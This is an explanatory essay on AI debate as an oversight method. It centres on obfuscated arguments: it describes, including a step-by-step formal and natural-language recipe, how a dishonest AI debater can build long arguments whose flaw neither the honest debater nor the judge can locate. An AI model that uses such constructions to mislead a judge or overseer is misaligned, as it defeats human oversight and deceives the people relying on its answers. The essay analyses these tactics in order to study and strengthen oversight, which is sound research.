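# What an honest AI debater can do when it cannot find the flaw in an argument

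## How a debater can know a conclusion is false without knowing which step fails

AI debate is a proposed way to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for their answers to a question before a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI. The judge could not work out the answer alone and can check only small claims directly. Developers would train the debaters by rewarding whichever one the judge picks, hoping that honesty is the winning strategy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI.

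In the game, both debaters see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and decides who wins and who loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute until they reach something the judge can settle, without listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

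A complete case for an answer is structured like a tree. The answer rests on a few subclaims, which rest on smaller subclaims, down to leaves small enough for the judge to check directly. A hard question may need a tree with more leaves than anyone could read, and a debate visits only one. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Filan (2021), the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that one debater has the tree in its head and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a strong opponent who benefits from finding a flawed leaf can lead the judge only to a sound one, the judge learns something about all the leaves nobody checked. This works only if the opponent is strong. Barnes says in the same interview that a win is evidence for an answer on the assumption that the other side raised all the relevant criticisms.

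To win the game that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, speakers lose points for every argument they leave unanswered. The AI game's rule follows from the tree, because a debater that had to answer every argument would have to go through the whole tree, and the debate could not be short. The proposal therefore depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

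The rule works especially well for counting primes. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a wrong figure for the number of primes below some large limit. The honest debater asks for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong too, and the honest debater says which. They keep splitting the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Thirty splits are enough for a range of a billion numbers. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's human debate trials of late 2019, gives a small example. The dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight), then has to defend five primes up to 10 (there are four), and finally two primes between 5 and 10, where 7 is the only one.

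At every step of that game, though, the honest debater has to know which half is wrong. In their theoretical results, Irving and colleagues assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always count both halves to find out. Under that assumption, Irving and colleagues prove that debate before a judge of modest ability can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may have good reason to believe that a conclusion is false without knowing which step fails.

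People often know that a conclusion is false before they can say which step fails. A physicist shown a blueprint for a perpetual motion machine knows it won't run, because no machine creates energy, but may still need days to find which weight or magnet the inventor got wrong. Barnes and Christiano give a general reason in *Debate update*, the report that followed the 2019 trials. An expert's confidence often comes from sophisticated concepts and long experience that a layperson can't follow. The expert may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer, yet unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence using only steps a layperson can check. When the opponent then presents an argument in steps a layperson can follow, the expert's concepts may not correspond to those steps, so they don't help to find the bad one.

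In the 2019 trials, Barnes and colleagues assumed that an argument was correct if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it. An honest debater who knew the conclusion was false but could not find the false step would therefore lose. A dishonest debater could exploit this rule by making up a very large argument that was slightly wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, one for a false conclusion whose few false steps neither debater can locate.

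### The RSA-2048 example

A clear example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the security company RSA Laboratories made by multiplying two large primes and then published as a challenge to anyone who could recover the primes. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 is composite and runs a primality test, which can show this without finding a factor. One old test uses a theorem of Fermat's: if N is an odd prime, then dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, and dividing it by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. A computer can do the same calculation for RSA-2048 almost instantly. The honest debater's argument then has two parts, that the theorem is true and that it makes the test reliable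 whenever the test marks a number as composite.

The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors. It picks some X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

This doesn't quite work as stated, because one of the two factors lies below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other above it. If X is below the square root, claim 2 is false, and if X is above it, claim 1 is false. A debater who knows how RSA Laboratories built the number can therefore always name a false claim. Limiting claim 2 to the numbers from X up to the square root fixes this. The dishonest argument still covers every case it needs to, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Exactly one claim is now false, and the dishonest debater chooses X so that both sides think each claim is equally likely to be the false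 one.

The honest debater can only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong, because the primality test is sound, and that it can't say which. If it could reliably say which, it could factor the number. It would name the half that contains the smaller factor, then the half of that half, and after about a thousand correct answers it would have the factor, because the factor has at most 1,024 binary digits. The prime-counting game uses the same halving, but a debater with enough computing power could find the error in that game. Finding the error here means factoring the number, which is a famous hard problem.

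RSA-2048 is still hard to factor. Nobody had published its factors by early December 2026, though smaller numbers from the same challenge have been factored in quick succession. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. That was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, who still considers RSA-2048 out of reach of classical computers. In December, news came that OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in some cryptography, but those findings did not break RSA-2048, according to a Financial Times report relayed in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

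The dishonest debater can give the same reply, which is a problem for the judge. It can say that its own argument is good, so some step of the primality proof must be wrong, though it doesn't know which. If both sides keep breaking their steps into smaller ones, they always arrive at a small statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because the two arguments look too different. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a primality proof is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is strong evidence for the proof but very weak evidence for an argument whose flaw can only be found by factoring. They worry about cases where the contrast is less clear, and they note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

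### How to build an obfuscated argument on purpose

An appendix to Barnes and Christiano contains a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim, provided the debater has a supply of propositions that nobody can judge to be true or false. RSA-2048 is therefore not an isolated case, even though its difficulty comes from a problem that cryptographers chose for being difficult.

Say the debater must defend F, which is false. The notation P ⇒ Q means "P implies Q", and such a statement is false only when P is true and Q is false. The debater picks a proposition A that has an even chance of being true and argues for F by claiming A, and claiming A ⇒ F. To defend A, it picks another even-odds proposition B. To defend A ⇒ F, it picks a third, C. That gives four leaves:

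- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The reasoning from these leaves to F is valid, so an honest debater will find no bad inference in it. Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 together give A, leaves 2.1 and 2.2 together give A ⇒ F, and those two conclusions give F. Since F is false, some leaf must be false, and the table shows which.

| If A is | and | then the only false leaf is |
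|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |
| false | B is true | 1.1 |
| false | B is false | 1.2 |

In the first row, A and C are true and F is false, so A ⇒ F is false. Leaf 2.1 is false because its premise, C, is true and its conclusion, A ⇒ F, is false. Leaf 2.2 is true because its premise is false, and leaves 1.1 and 1.2 are true because their conclusion, A, is true. The same reasoning shows that each of the other rows has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent, each of the four leaves is equally likely to be the false one, so the honest debater can be certain that F is false and still have no better than a one in four chance of identifying the false leaf.

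The dishonest debater can keep going, because it can use a fresh even-odds proposition Q to split any claim P into Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. Both parts are true if P is true, but if P is false, exactly one part is false, and Q determines which. Each round therefore doubles the number of leaves while keeping exactly one false. After one more round there are eight leaves, each with a one in eight chance of being false, and further rounds can make that chance as low as the debater likes.

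Most debates are not about formal logic, and Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for arguments in ordinary language. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend, true or false, and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to give the answer real support if the judge wrongly accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure for each of those two claims.

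If the subclaim were almost certainly false whenever the answer is wrong, the honest debater would attack the subclaim. If it were almost certainly true, the honest debater would attack the step from the subclaim to the answer. Because the chance is 50%, the honest debater has no reason to prefer either target. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true, which is easy, or has collected false claims that it may take for granted, and with enough of those it can defend nearly anything.

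The recipe doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the flaw is, and it works better if the debater doesn't know. Some debate rules let debaters question each other about what they meant, and a debater that knows where its error is might reveal it when questioned.

### The physics debates

The evidence that people can do this outside logic comes from the OpenAI trials. Two people who understood physics stood in for the AI debaters and argued about a problem from the book *Thinking Physics*. One defended the right answer, honestly throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge without that understanding had to pick between them. The problems are short and need careful use of concepts more than mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than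 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

At first, debaters wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and large numbers of workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, were to judge the transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the online workers tended to rush. Even when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could talk to the debaters, the debates did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team then replaced the statistical comparison with the 90% target, which was quicker to check, and began changing the rules.

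Under the new rules, each debater made two to four claims within 250 characters, the other side raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the narrow point that remained at the end. A debater could also cross-examine an earlier copy of its opponent that had not seen the rest of the debate, which made it hard for the opponent to redefine its words when convenient. Since human debaters can't be copied, in one version a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered instead.

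The team also became more selective about judges. Workers from Positly, a recruitment service for online studies, had judged poorly, apparently because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano report that the team then screened for people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful readers who still found the debate problems hard.

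The new rules were a response to evasion and ambiguity, and did nothing about obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano can tell, a dishonest debater can construct one for every physics question they had been studying. They give three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of sub-questions whose dishonest answers are together supposed to imply the dishonest answer at the top. Nobody can tell which of the first branches contains the error, and Barnes and Christiano see no easy way to find it without checking each node.

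Years before Barnes and Christiano's work, Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out that debate might fail where good play is computationally infeasible. Barnes and Christiano add that people arguing in natural language can often create such situations deliberately. They give examples showing that this can happen, but almost no measurements, and no figure for how often judges fell for an obfuscated argument. When a reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically", so a physicist new to the argument might spot the error in the train-track tree in five minutes. Barnes and Christiano also say that the tactic's value is less clear in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has plenty of other ways to cause confusion. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which was closer to having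 people play the game as cunningly as they could and changing the rules when the honest side lost.

Still, even the possibility of a winning dishonest strategy is a problem for a training method. Training selects for whatever wins, so if such a strategy exists and a model can learn it, a low success rate among a handful of human contractors is little reassurance.

### What the judge sees

The judge has a long argument to assess, and every step checked so far has been fine. One debater says the chance of an error anywhere is small enough for the judge to trust the conclusion. The other makes an unlocated objection, saying that there is an error but not where it is. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no better objection to make, but a dishonest debater can use the same words against a true argument.

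Barnes and Christiano compare a dishonest situation with an honest one. In the dishonest situation, a few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but there are too many steps to find a flaw by any simple search, and neither debater knows where to look. In the honest situation, the argument is true but complex and conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one step is false, and it also has too many steps for anyone to check them all. Every step of the true argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest, obfuscated argument, so a judge who can check only a few steps will rarely find a flawed one.

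Honest and obfuscated arguments can both be assembled to fit a conclusion, rather than being the reason anyone came to believe it, so that feature doesn't distinguish them. An honest debater may have reached the answer by a shortcut or a trained intuition that the judge can't follow, and must then either justify the intuition or give a longer argument that doesn't rely on it. Length doesn't distinguish the two kinds of argument either, because the honest arguments in the physics debates were also long.

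An expert may well find the obfuscated argument suspicious, but that helps only if the expert can explain why to the judge. Often the reason is a feeling, built up over many solved problems, that this way of setting up the question will get messy. The comments under *Debate update* give nearly this example. The reader who had asked about other experts also noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball-on-a-string debate looked like those of a person who knew only that the conclusion was false. The honest debater had doubted every part equally, which looks to the judge the same as having no specific objection.

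The judge therefore can't simply accept or ignore all objections that don't identify the flawed step. Researchers want a debate protocol to be complete, meaning that a debater defending a true answer can win, and sound, meaning that a debater defending a false answer can be beaten. Accepting all such objections gives up completeness, because a dishonest debater can raise one against any long true argument, and ignoring them gives up soundness, because obfuscated arguments can then win.

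### An argument with 64 leaves

Suppose the honest debater's opponent builds an argument that needs all 64 of its leaves. All the leaves are true if the conclusion is true, but exactly one is false if the conclusion is false, and neither debater nor the judge knows which. The honest debater also has separate evidence that doesn't bear on any particular leaf but makes it 95% sure that the conclusion is false.

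The splitting rule from formal logic produces an argument of this kind. The debater splits the conclusion F into A ⇒ F and (A ⇒ F) ⇒ F, then splits every part again with new propositions, for six rounds in all, which gives 64 leaves. If F is true, all 64 leaves are true, because splitting a true claim yields only true claims. The debater can build the tree without knowing whether F is true.

The honest debater spreads its 95% confidence evenly over 64 leaves, so it gives each one about a 1.5% chance of being false. If asked about any one leaf, it has to say that the leaf is very probably true. The original rule still requires it to pick one to attack, so it would pick the wrong leaf and lose more than 98 debates in 100, even though it has excellent grounds for its view.

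Spot checks don't help the judge much. Suppose the judge starts out undecided, at 50%, and checks one leaf at random. The leaf is true, as it would be 63 times in 64 even if the conclusion were false. The judge's probability that the conclusion is false drops from 50% to 49.6%. After 32 leaves, all true, it is down to one in three. The judge can be sure the conclusion is true only after checking all 64, and a judge with time for that doesn't need a debate. As Barnes and Christiano remark, the debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws. This is why they retreated from the early hope that debate could reach PSPACE. They now think that debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for the debater to write down and for a checker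 using random numbers to verify.

If the honest debater's 95% confidence is well calibrated, then in one out of twenty debates like this the conclusion is true and every leaf is sound. The honest debater will still sincerely attack the conclusion, on evidence that looked just as good as in the other nineteen, and the judge would be right to rule against the debater.

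## Citing evidence against the conclusion

The honest debater in the 64-leaf example can tell the judge why it thinks there is an error somewhere. It can't fault any step, but it has better reason to think the conclusion false than anyone has to think all 64 leaves true. The judge can then assess the evidence behind the debater's 95% figure as well as the leaves.

In a valid argument, the conclusion C must be true if all the premises are true. So if C is false, at least one premise is false. A debater who shows that C is false therefore shows that the argument fails, even without identifying the false premise. Showing that a premise is false also defeats the argument, but it doesn't show that C is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

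### Moore's reversal

G. E. Moore made this reversal famous in the first half of the twentieth century. He used it against sceptics, who argued that nobody knows whether physical objects exist, and against idealists, some of whom argued that time is unreal. Lycan reconstructs it in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*. If time is unreal, then nothing happens before anything else, so Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. But he did have breakfast before lunch, and he remembers it. So at least one premise of the argument against time is false, and Moore can know this without knowing what the premises are.

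Lycan argues that a valid argument shows only that its premises and the denial of its conclusion can't all be true together. Logic doesn't settle which of them to give up, so the reader has to compare how plausible they are. The idealist J. M. E. McTaggart needed a premise about what kind of property being past or future is. Lycan thinks no reasonable person could be surer of that premise than of having had breakfast before lunch.

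Critics replied that Moore begs the question, because he assumes what the sceptic disputes. Lycan answers several of them, including Barry Stroud, who compares Moore to an apprentice detective investigating a murder in a country house. The victim's secretary gives the apprentice a list of everyone in the house. The apprentice eliminates everyone except the butler and announces that the butler did it. The master detective points out that someone may be missing from the list. It would be absurd for the apprentice to reply that the butler did it, so the detective must be wrong.

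Lycan replies that Moore only invites a comparison, which a critic can contest by producing a sceptical premise more plausible than Moore's claim to know that he has hands. He also thinks the analogy fails because the apprentice made a mistake anyone can recognise, trusting a list from someone who was himself a suspect, while Moore's belief that he has hands involves no such mistake.

Still, a debater can't simply cite its evidence against a conclusion if the opponent's argument gives reason to doubt that evidence. In the detective story, the apprentice's confidence depends on the list, and the detective's objection is about the list. Conservation of energy is an excellent reason to reject the perpetual motion blueprint if the inventor claims only to have arranged the weights cleverly. But if the inventor's argument includes new measurements in which energy appears from nowhere, the physicist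 has to defend the experiments behind the law, not just repeat it.

Another critic, Peter Unger, called Moore dogmatic, arguing that nobody has a right to hold a belief regardless of the evidence. According to Lycan, Moore lets science correct common sense, as astronomy did when it showed that the earth moves, and only refuses to give up common sense for a bare philosophical premise. A debater's opponent may have evidence as good as the astronomers', so the debater needs a confidence that evidence can lower, such as 95% rather than 100%, which no evidence can change.

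Obfuscated arguments also have many more premises than the arguments Moore answered. In a passage Lycan quotes, Moore discusses four assumptions behind a sceptical argument of Bertrand Russell's. He is more certain that he knows he is looking at a pencil than that any single one of them is true, "let alone all four". An honest debater facing 64 leaves can't say the same of each leaf, because it is 95% sure that the conclusion is false but about 98.5% sure of each leaf. It can rely only on the comparison with all the leaves together, which it thinks have a 5% chance of all being true. Each leaf is probably true although the set probably contains a false one, just as each ticket in a 64-ticket raffle will probably lose although one must win.

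### What spot checks do to a 5% prior

If the debater is 95% sure that the conclusion is false, its prior, the probability it gives the conclusion before looking at the opponent's argument, is 5%. To update the prior with Bayes' rule, the debater writes it as odds, here 1 to 19, and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false.

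At first, the only new evidence is that the opponent has produced a 64-leaf argument. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because the splitting rule and the recipe from Barnes and Christiano work whether the conclusion is true or false, so the odds stay at 1 to 19. If a debater could build such an argument only half as often for a false conclusion as for a true one, the ratio would be 2, and the probability would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

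Checking leaves does provide information. Suppose the judge checks k of the 64 leaves at random and finds them all true. If the conclusion is true, this was bound to happen. If it is false, one leaf is false, and the judge's sample missed it with probability 1 − k/64. So:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − k/64)

After 16 checks the ratio is 4/3, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 4 to 57, or a probability of 6.6%. The table gives the results for a judge who accepts the debater's 5% and for one who starts undecided.

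| Leaves checked, all true | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the conclusion is true, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.33 | 6.6% | 57% |
| 32 | 2 | 9.5% | 67% |
| 48 | 4 | 17% | 80% |
| 60 | 16 | 46% | 94% |
| 63 | 64 | 77% | 98% |

A judge who starts out giving the conclusion a 5% chance of being true needs 61 checks that find no flaw before it is more likely true than false, while an undecided judge leans towards it after one. So if the judge believes the debater, the opponent's argument hardly matters until the judge has read nearly all of it.

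The calculation assumes that the judge picks the leaves at random, without influence from the debater defending them. It also keeps the example's assumptions about the single false leaf and the separate evidence. If there were four false leaves, 16 clean checks would raise the probability from 5% to about 15%, roughly as much as 44 clean checks would if there were only one.

The result also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes at the leaves, and it is very sensitive to this assumption. If the judge misses a false leaf one time in ten when checking it, checking all 64 leaves gives a likelihood ratio of only 10, and the probability stops at 34%.

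The calculation also assumes that the judge shares the prior, which is the hard part in practice. A debater attacking a true conclusion can also say "I am 95% sure." If honest and dishonest debaters say it equally often, the statement's likelihood ratio is 1, like the obfuscated argument's, and the judge stays at 50%. To move the judge, the honest debater has to show where its confidence comes from. The source may be a rival argument that the judge can check, a track record on similar questions, or an intuition that the debater learned from data and can't lay out in steps.

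### A rival argument the judge can check

A short argument for the opposite conclusion is the best reason a debater can give for rejecting a conclusion. The primality test in the RSA-2048 debate is the clearest example, because the judge doesn't have to trust the debater's confidence.

A short rival argument helps even a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose the rival argument has four leaves, one of which is false if the conclusion is false. If the judge who overlooks one false leaf in ten checks all four and finds nothing wrong, the judge's confidence in the rival conclusion rises from 50% to 91%. Four clean checks on the 64-leaf argument would have raised the same judge's confidence in its conclusion from 50% to only 51%.

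In the lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Voevodsky recalls a dispute of this kind over a theorem that he and Michael Kapranov published in 1989, connecting two classes of mathematical objects called ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted a paper whose argument implied that the theorem was false. Simpson said he had a counterexample, but he could not show where the proof went wrong. He was right that the theorem was false, but Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

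Voevodsky says the dispute took so long to settle partly because Simpson couldn't locate the error in the proof. This left it unclear whether the mistake was in the theorem or in the counterexample, and each side could cite its own result as evidence that the other's was wrong. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, but none of them challenged its authors. That was a sensible way to treat a doubtful result, but a judge who has to name a winner can't leave the question open.

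To break the tie, someone has to check one of the two arguments completely, and the shorter one is easier to check. The judge should therefore credit a rival argument only as far as the judge can check it. A dishonest debater can also offer a rival argument, and if that argument has 64 leaves, the judge faces two obfuscated arguments instead of one.

### A track record on similar questions

Sometimes the debater has no argument that the judge could follow, but it has a good track record. Suppose it was 95% sure of its answer to each of 100 earlier questions of the same kind, and 95 of those answers were correct. The judge can then adopt the 5% prior without understanding the reasons for it.

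A debater's record on earlier questions can help the judge only if someone settled those questions independently and the new question really resembles them. The debater must also have had the same incentives then as now, which is harder to arrange. If both debaters are copies of one model, they have the same general record, so the judge can't use it to decide which copy to believe. A model's accuracy when it answers freely is also weak evidence of its honesty when its reward depends on defending an assigned side.

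A more useful record would count how often the conclusion was false when a debater said, during a debate, that it had strong evidence against it. But suppose half the conclusions were true and debaters said this about every conclusion they had to attack. The record would then show them right half the time, and the judge would learn nothing from the next such statement.

Voevodsky's second explanation for why his theorem was accepted for so long is that mathematicians rely on reputations, and by 1998 he and Kapranov both had strong ones. He describes the same problem with his 1992–93 paper *Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers*. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work, and none noticed a mistake in a key lemma. Voevodsky found it himself in 1999–2000, when the mathematician Pierre Deligne was taking notes at his lectures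 and checking every step. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it looks like arguments they know to be correct.

An author's record can give readers a reason to believe a result, but it can also stop them from looking for errors. When it does, years of apparent scrutiny add less support than they seem to. A false step also need not make a conclusion false. Voevodsky could not save the original lemma, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for every application of the original.

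### Learned knowledge with no step-by-step justification

Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things: reasoning through implications step by step, as in logic or computation, and learning from data and generalising, as a doctor does after seeing thousands of rashes. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. The expert's feeling that an argument will get messy is the second kind. Barnes told a reader of *Debate update* that debate probably doesn't work very well for supervising that kind of knowledge.

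People have a milder version of this difficulty with each other. Ballantyne points out in *The Fog of Debate* that the argument on which someone bases a belief can differ from the one they use to persuade others. People usually offer a sketch, which he compares to an IOU for a fuller argument. A listener with different evidence may be unable to fill in the missing parts, and may take the sketch for a non sequitur. The speaker could in principle supply the details, but an AI debater relying on learned intuition may have none to supply, because it never reached its belief through a series of steps.

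This makes intuition the hardest of the three grounds for the judge to trust. The judge has no steps to check and sees only the debater's report of what it feels, which a dishonest debater can copy word for word. People could test the debater's intuition by giving it questions with known answers and counting how often its hunches are right. That could work for textbook physics, but it works less well for the questions they most want debate for, because they have no other way to find the answers. Hunches that are reliable on ordinary problems may also be unreliable on an argument designed so that the debater's usual concepts don't apply.

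In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think AI systems will usually know things in this way. Earlier theory assumed that an AI's advantage over people was computational, meaning that it could solve harder problems. Lechner and colleagues argue that the advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the universe that people haven't. They reason that a machine built under the known laws of physics probably can't solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. If this is right, an AI debater's best reason for rejecting a conclusion will often be the kind a judge can give the least weight.

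Their mathematical results add a further difficulty, which is that debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge. They model debate as a long series of questions. After arguing each one, the two debaters see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. In one example, nearly every question has the same true answer and two possible arguments for it. Only one of these arguments is safe from refutation before this judge, and which one varies arbitrarily from question to question. A debater who guesses will be wrong about half the time, and its opponent can then get the judge to reject a true answer.

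In the same example, opposed debaters can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, even when each minimises its worst-case regret, meaning its avoidable losses. Debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. In the model, every true answer has an argument the judge will accept, but a debater can know the answer without knowing that argument. When a debater relies on a learned intuition, such an argument may not exist.

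Giving confident debaters the benefit of the doubt is risky, because Lechner and colleagues also show that a judge's errors can multiply. For every d, there are problems that debaters could learn with at most d mistakes under a perfect judge, but on which k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. A judge who sometimes believed a bluff could therefore lead the debaters to make many more errors than it made itself. Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems as worst cases, and their result doesn't show how often trained models would run into them. Barnes and Christiano themselves look outside debate for ways to trust what a model has learned from data, and mention an approach called learning the prior.

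### The same move against a surprising truth

A dishonest debater can cite evidence against any true conclusion that sounds false. The conclusion that the exponential time hypothesis is false would have been a good target. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true, and it holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. Researchers then derived many other results from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The proof gives an algorithm whose exponent grows roughly like n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any c above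 zero.

In a debate about that proof on the day it appeared, a dishonest debater would say that it can't fault a step, but that after 27 years of expert work on the hypothesis, a mistake somewhere in a long new proof is much more likely than the hypothesis being false. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would say almost the same thing. A judge who accepted a 5% prior for that reason would have rejected a true conclusion, and would have kept rejecting it through dozens of successful spot checks.

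The judge had something better than spot checks, however, because OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the running example, this is like checking all 64 leaves without error. If the conclusion were false, one of them would have failed, so a judge who started with any prior above zero should now be certain of the conclusion. The Computational Complexity post also lists follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali that aim for simplicity, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that a simpler refutation had appeared. An obfuscated argument can't survive this process, because a full check would reach the false leaf and each simplification would leave fewer steps where it could go unnoticed.

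The two debaters would also give different answers if the judge asked why they were confident. Nobody had proved the exponential time hypothesis, and a proof would also have settled the P versus NP problem. The debater defending the hypothesis could cite only experience, chiefly that researchers had looked for much faster algorithms and not found them. The honest debater in the RSA-2048 case has a test that the judge can run. No sound argument exists against a true conclusion, so a debater attacking one must offer a flawed rival argument or rely on its record or intuition. The judge can therefore safely give the move a lot of credit when it comes with a rival argument short enough to check in full.

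In many debates, like the physics ones in the OpenAI trials, there will be neither a short rival argument nor a computer-checked proof. An honest debater with a good intuition can then sound the same as a dishonest one without it.

The judge can at least check whether both debaters lower their confidence as they should. A debater who claims to be 95% sure that the argument has a flaw before any checks should be 83% sure after 48 clean ones and 54% sure after 60. If it still says 95%, it is either relying on evidence it hasn't mentioned or misreporting its confidence. An imitator can lower its figure on the same schedule, so this test doesn't expose it, but the test does limit how long it can credibly claim high confidence. That limit is of little use against an argument with thousands of leaves, because the judge will never check enough of them to lower the figure much.

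## Objecting that the argument is too long or too fragile

An honest debater with no rival argument to offer can still object to the length and structure of its opponent's argument. The judge can count the steps and see how they fit together without trusting anyone's intuition. If the argument needs every step, a single error ruins it, and each added step makes an error more likely.

### How small doubts add up

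Suppose an argument needs 64 leaves to be true, and the judge gives each a 1% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 are true is 0.99^64, or about 53%. The judge is then close to undecided about the conclusion, even though they are almost sure of every leaf.

This figure depends on how the errors are correlated. If all the leaves rely on one measurement, so that they are true or false together, the chance that all are true is 99%. If no two leaves can be false at once, the 64 error chances of 1% each add up to 64%, so the chance that all are true is 36%. Every other pattern of correlation gives a figure between 36% and 99%.

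The 64-leaf argument from the running example is at the bad end of this range, because at most one of its leaves can be false. The honest debater gives each leaf a 1.5% chance of being false. A judge who treated these errors as independent would calculate a 38% chance that every leaf is true, but the debater puts that chance at 5%.

It can be reasonable to believe every leaf and still reject the conclusion that follows from them. David Makinson described a case of this in 1965, now known as the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. Both attitudes are reasonable, even though the statements and the preface can't all be true. Makinson later concludes in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* that people can't rely on the rule that lets them join uncertain conclusions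 with "and", and he keeps it only in a weakened form that he calls "lossy".

Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) argues in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk* that deduction carries risk even when it starts from a single premise. In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter imagines a thinker who starts with a justified belief and reaches a conclusion through a very long series of small, competent deductions. Schechter argues that the thinker should suspect a mistake somewhere and so should not believe the conclusion. A judge can therefore reasonably doubt a very long argument even when nobody disputes its starting premise.

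### Why length alone is a weak objection

The same reasoning applies to true arguments of the same length, and honest debaters often need long ones. Barnes and Christiano published some of the honest argument trees from the OpenAI physics debates. Two had around 30 nodes each when the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost at one weak node in that tree, because nobody had thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest side would have had to restructure that part around all the forces on the iceberg.

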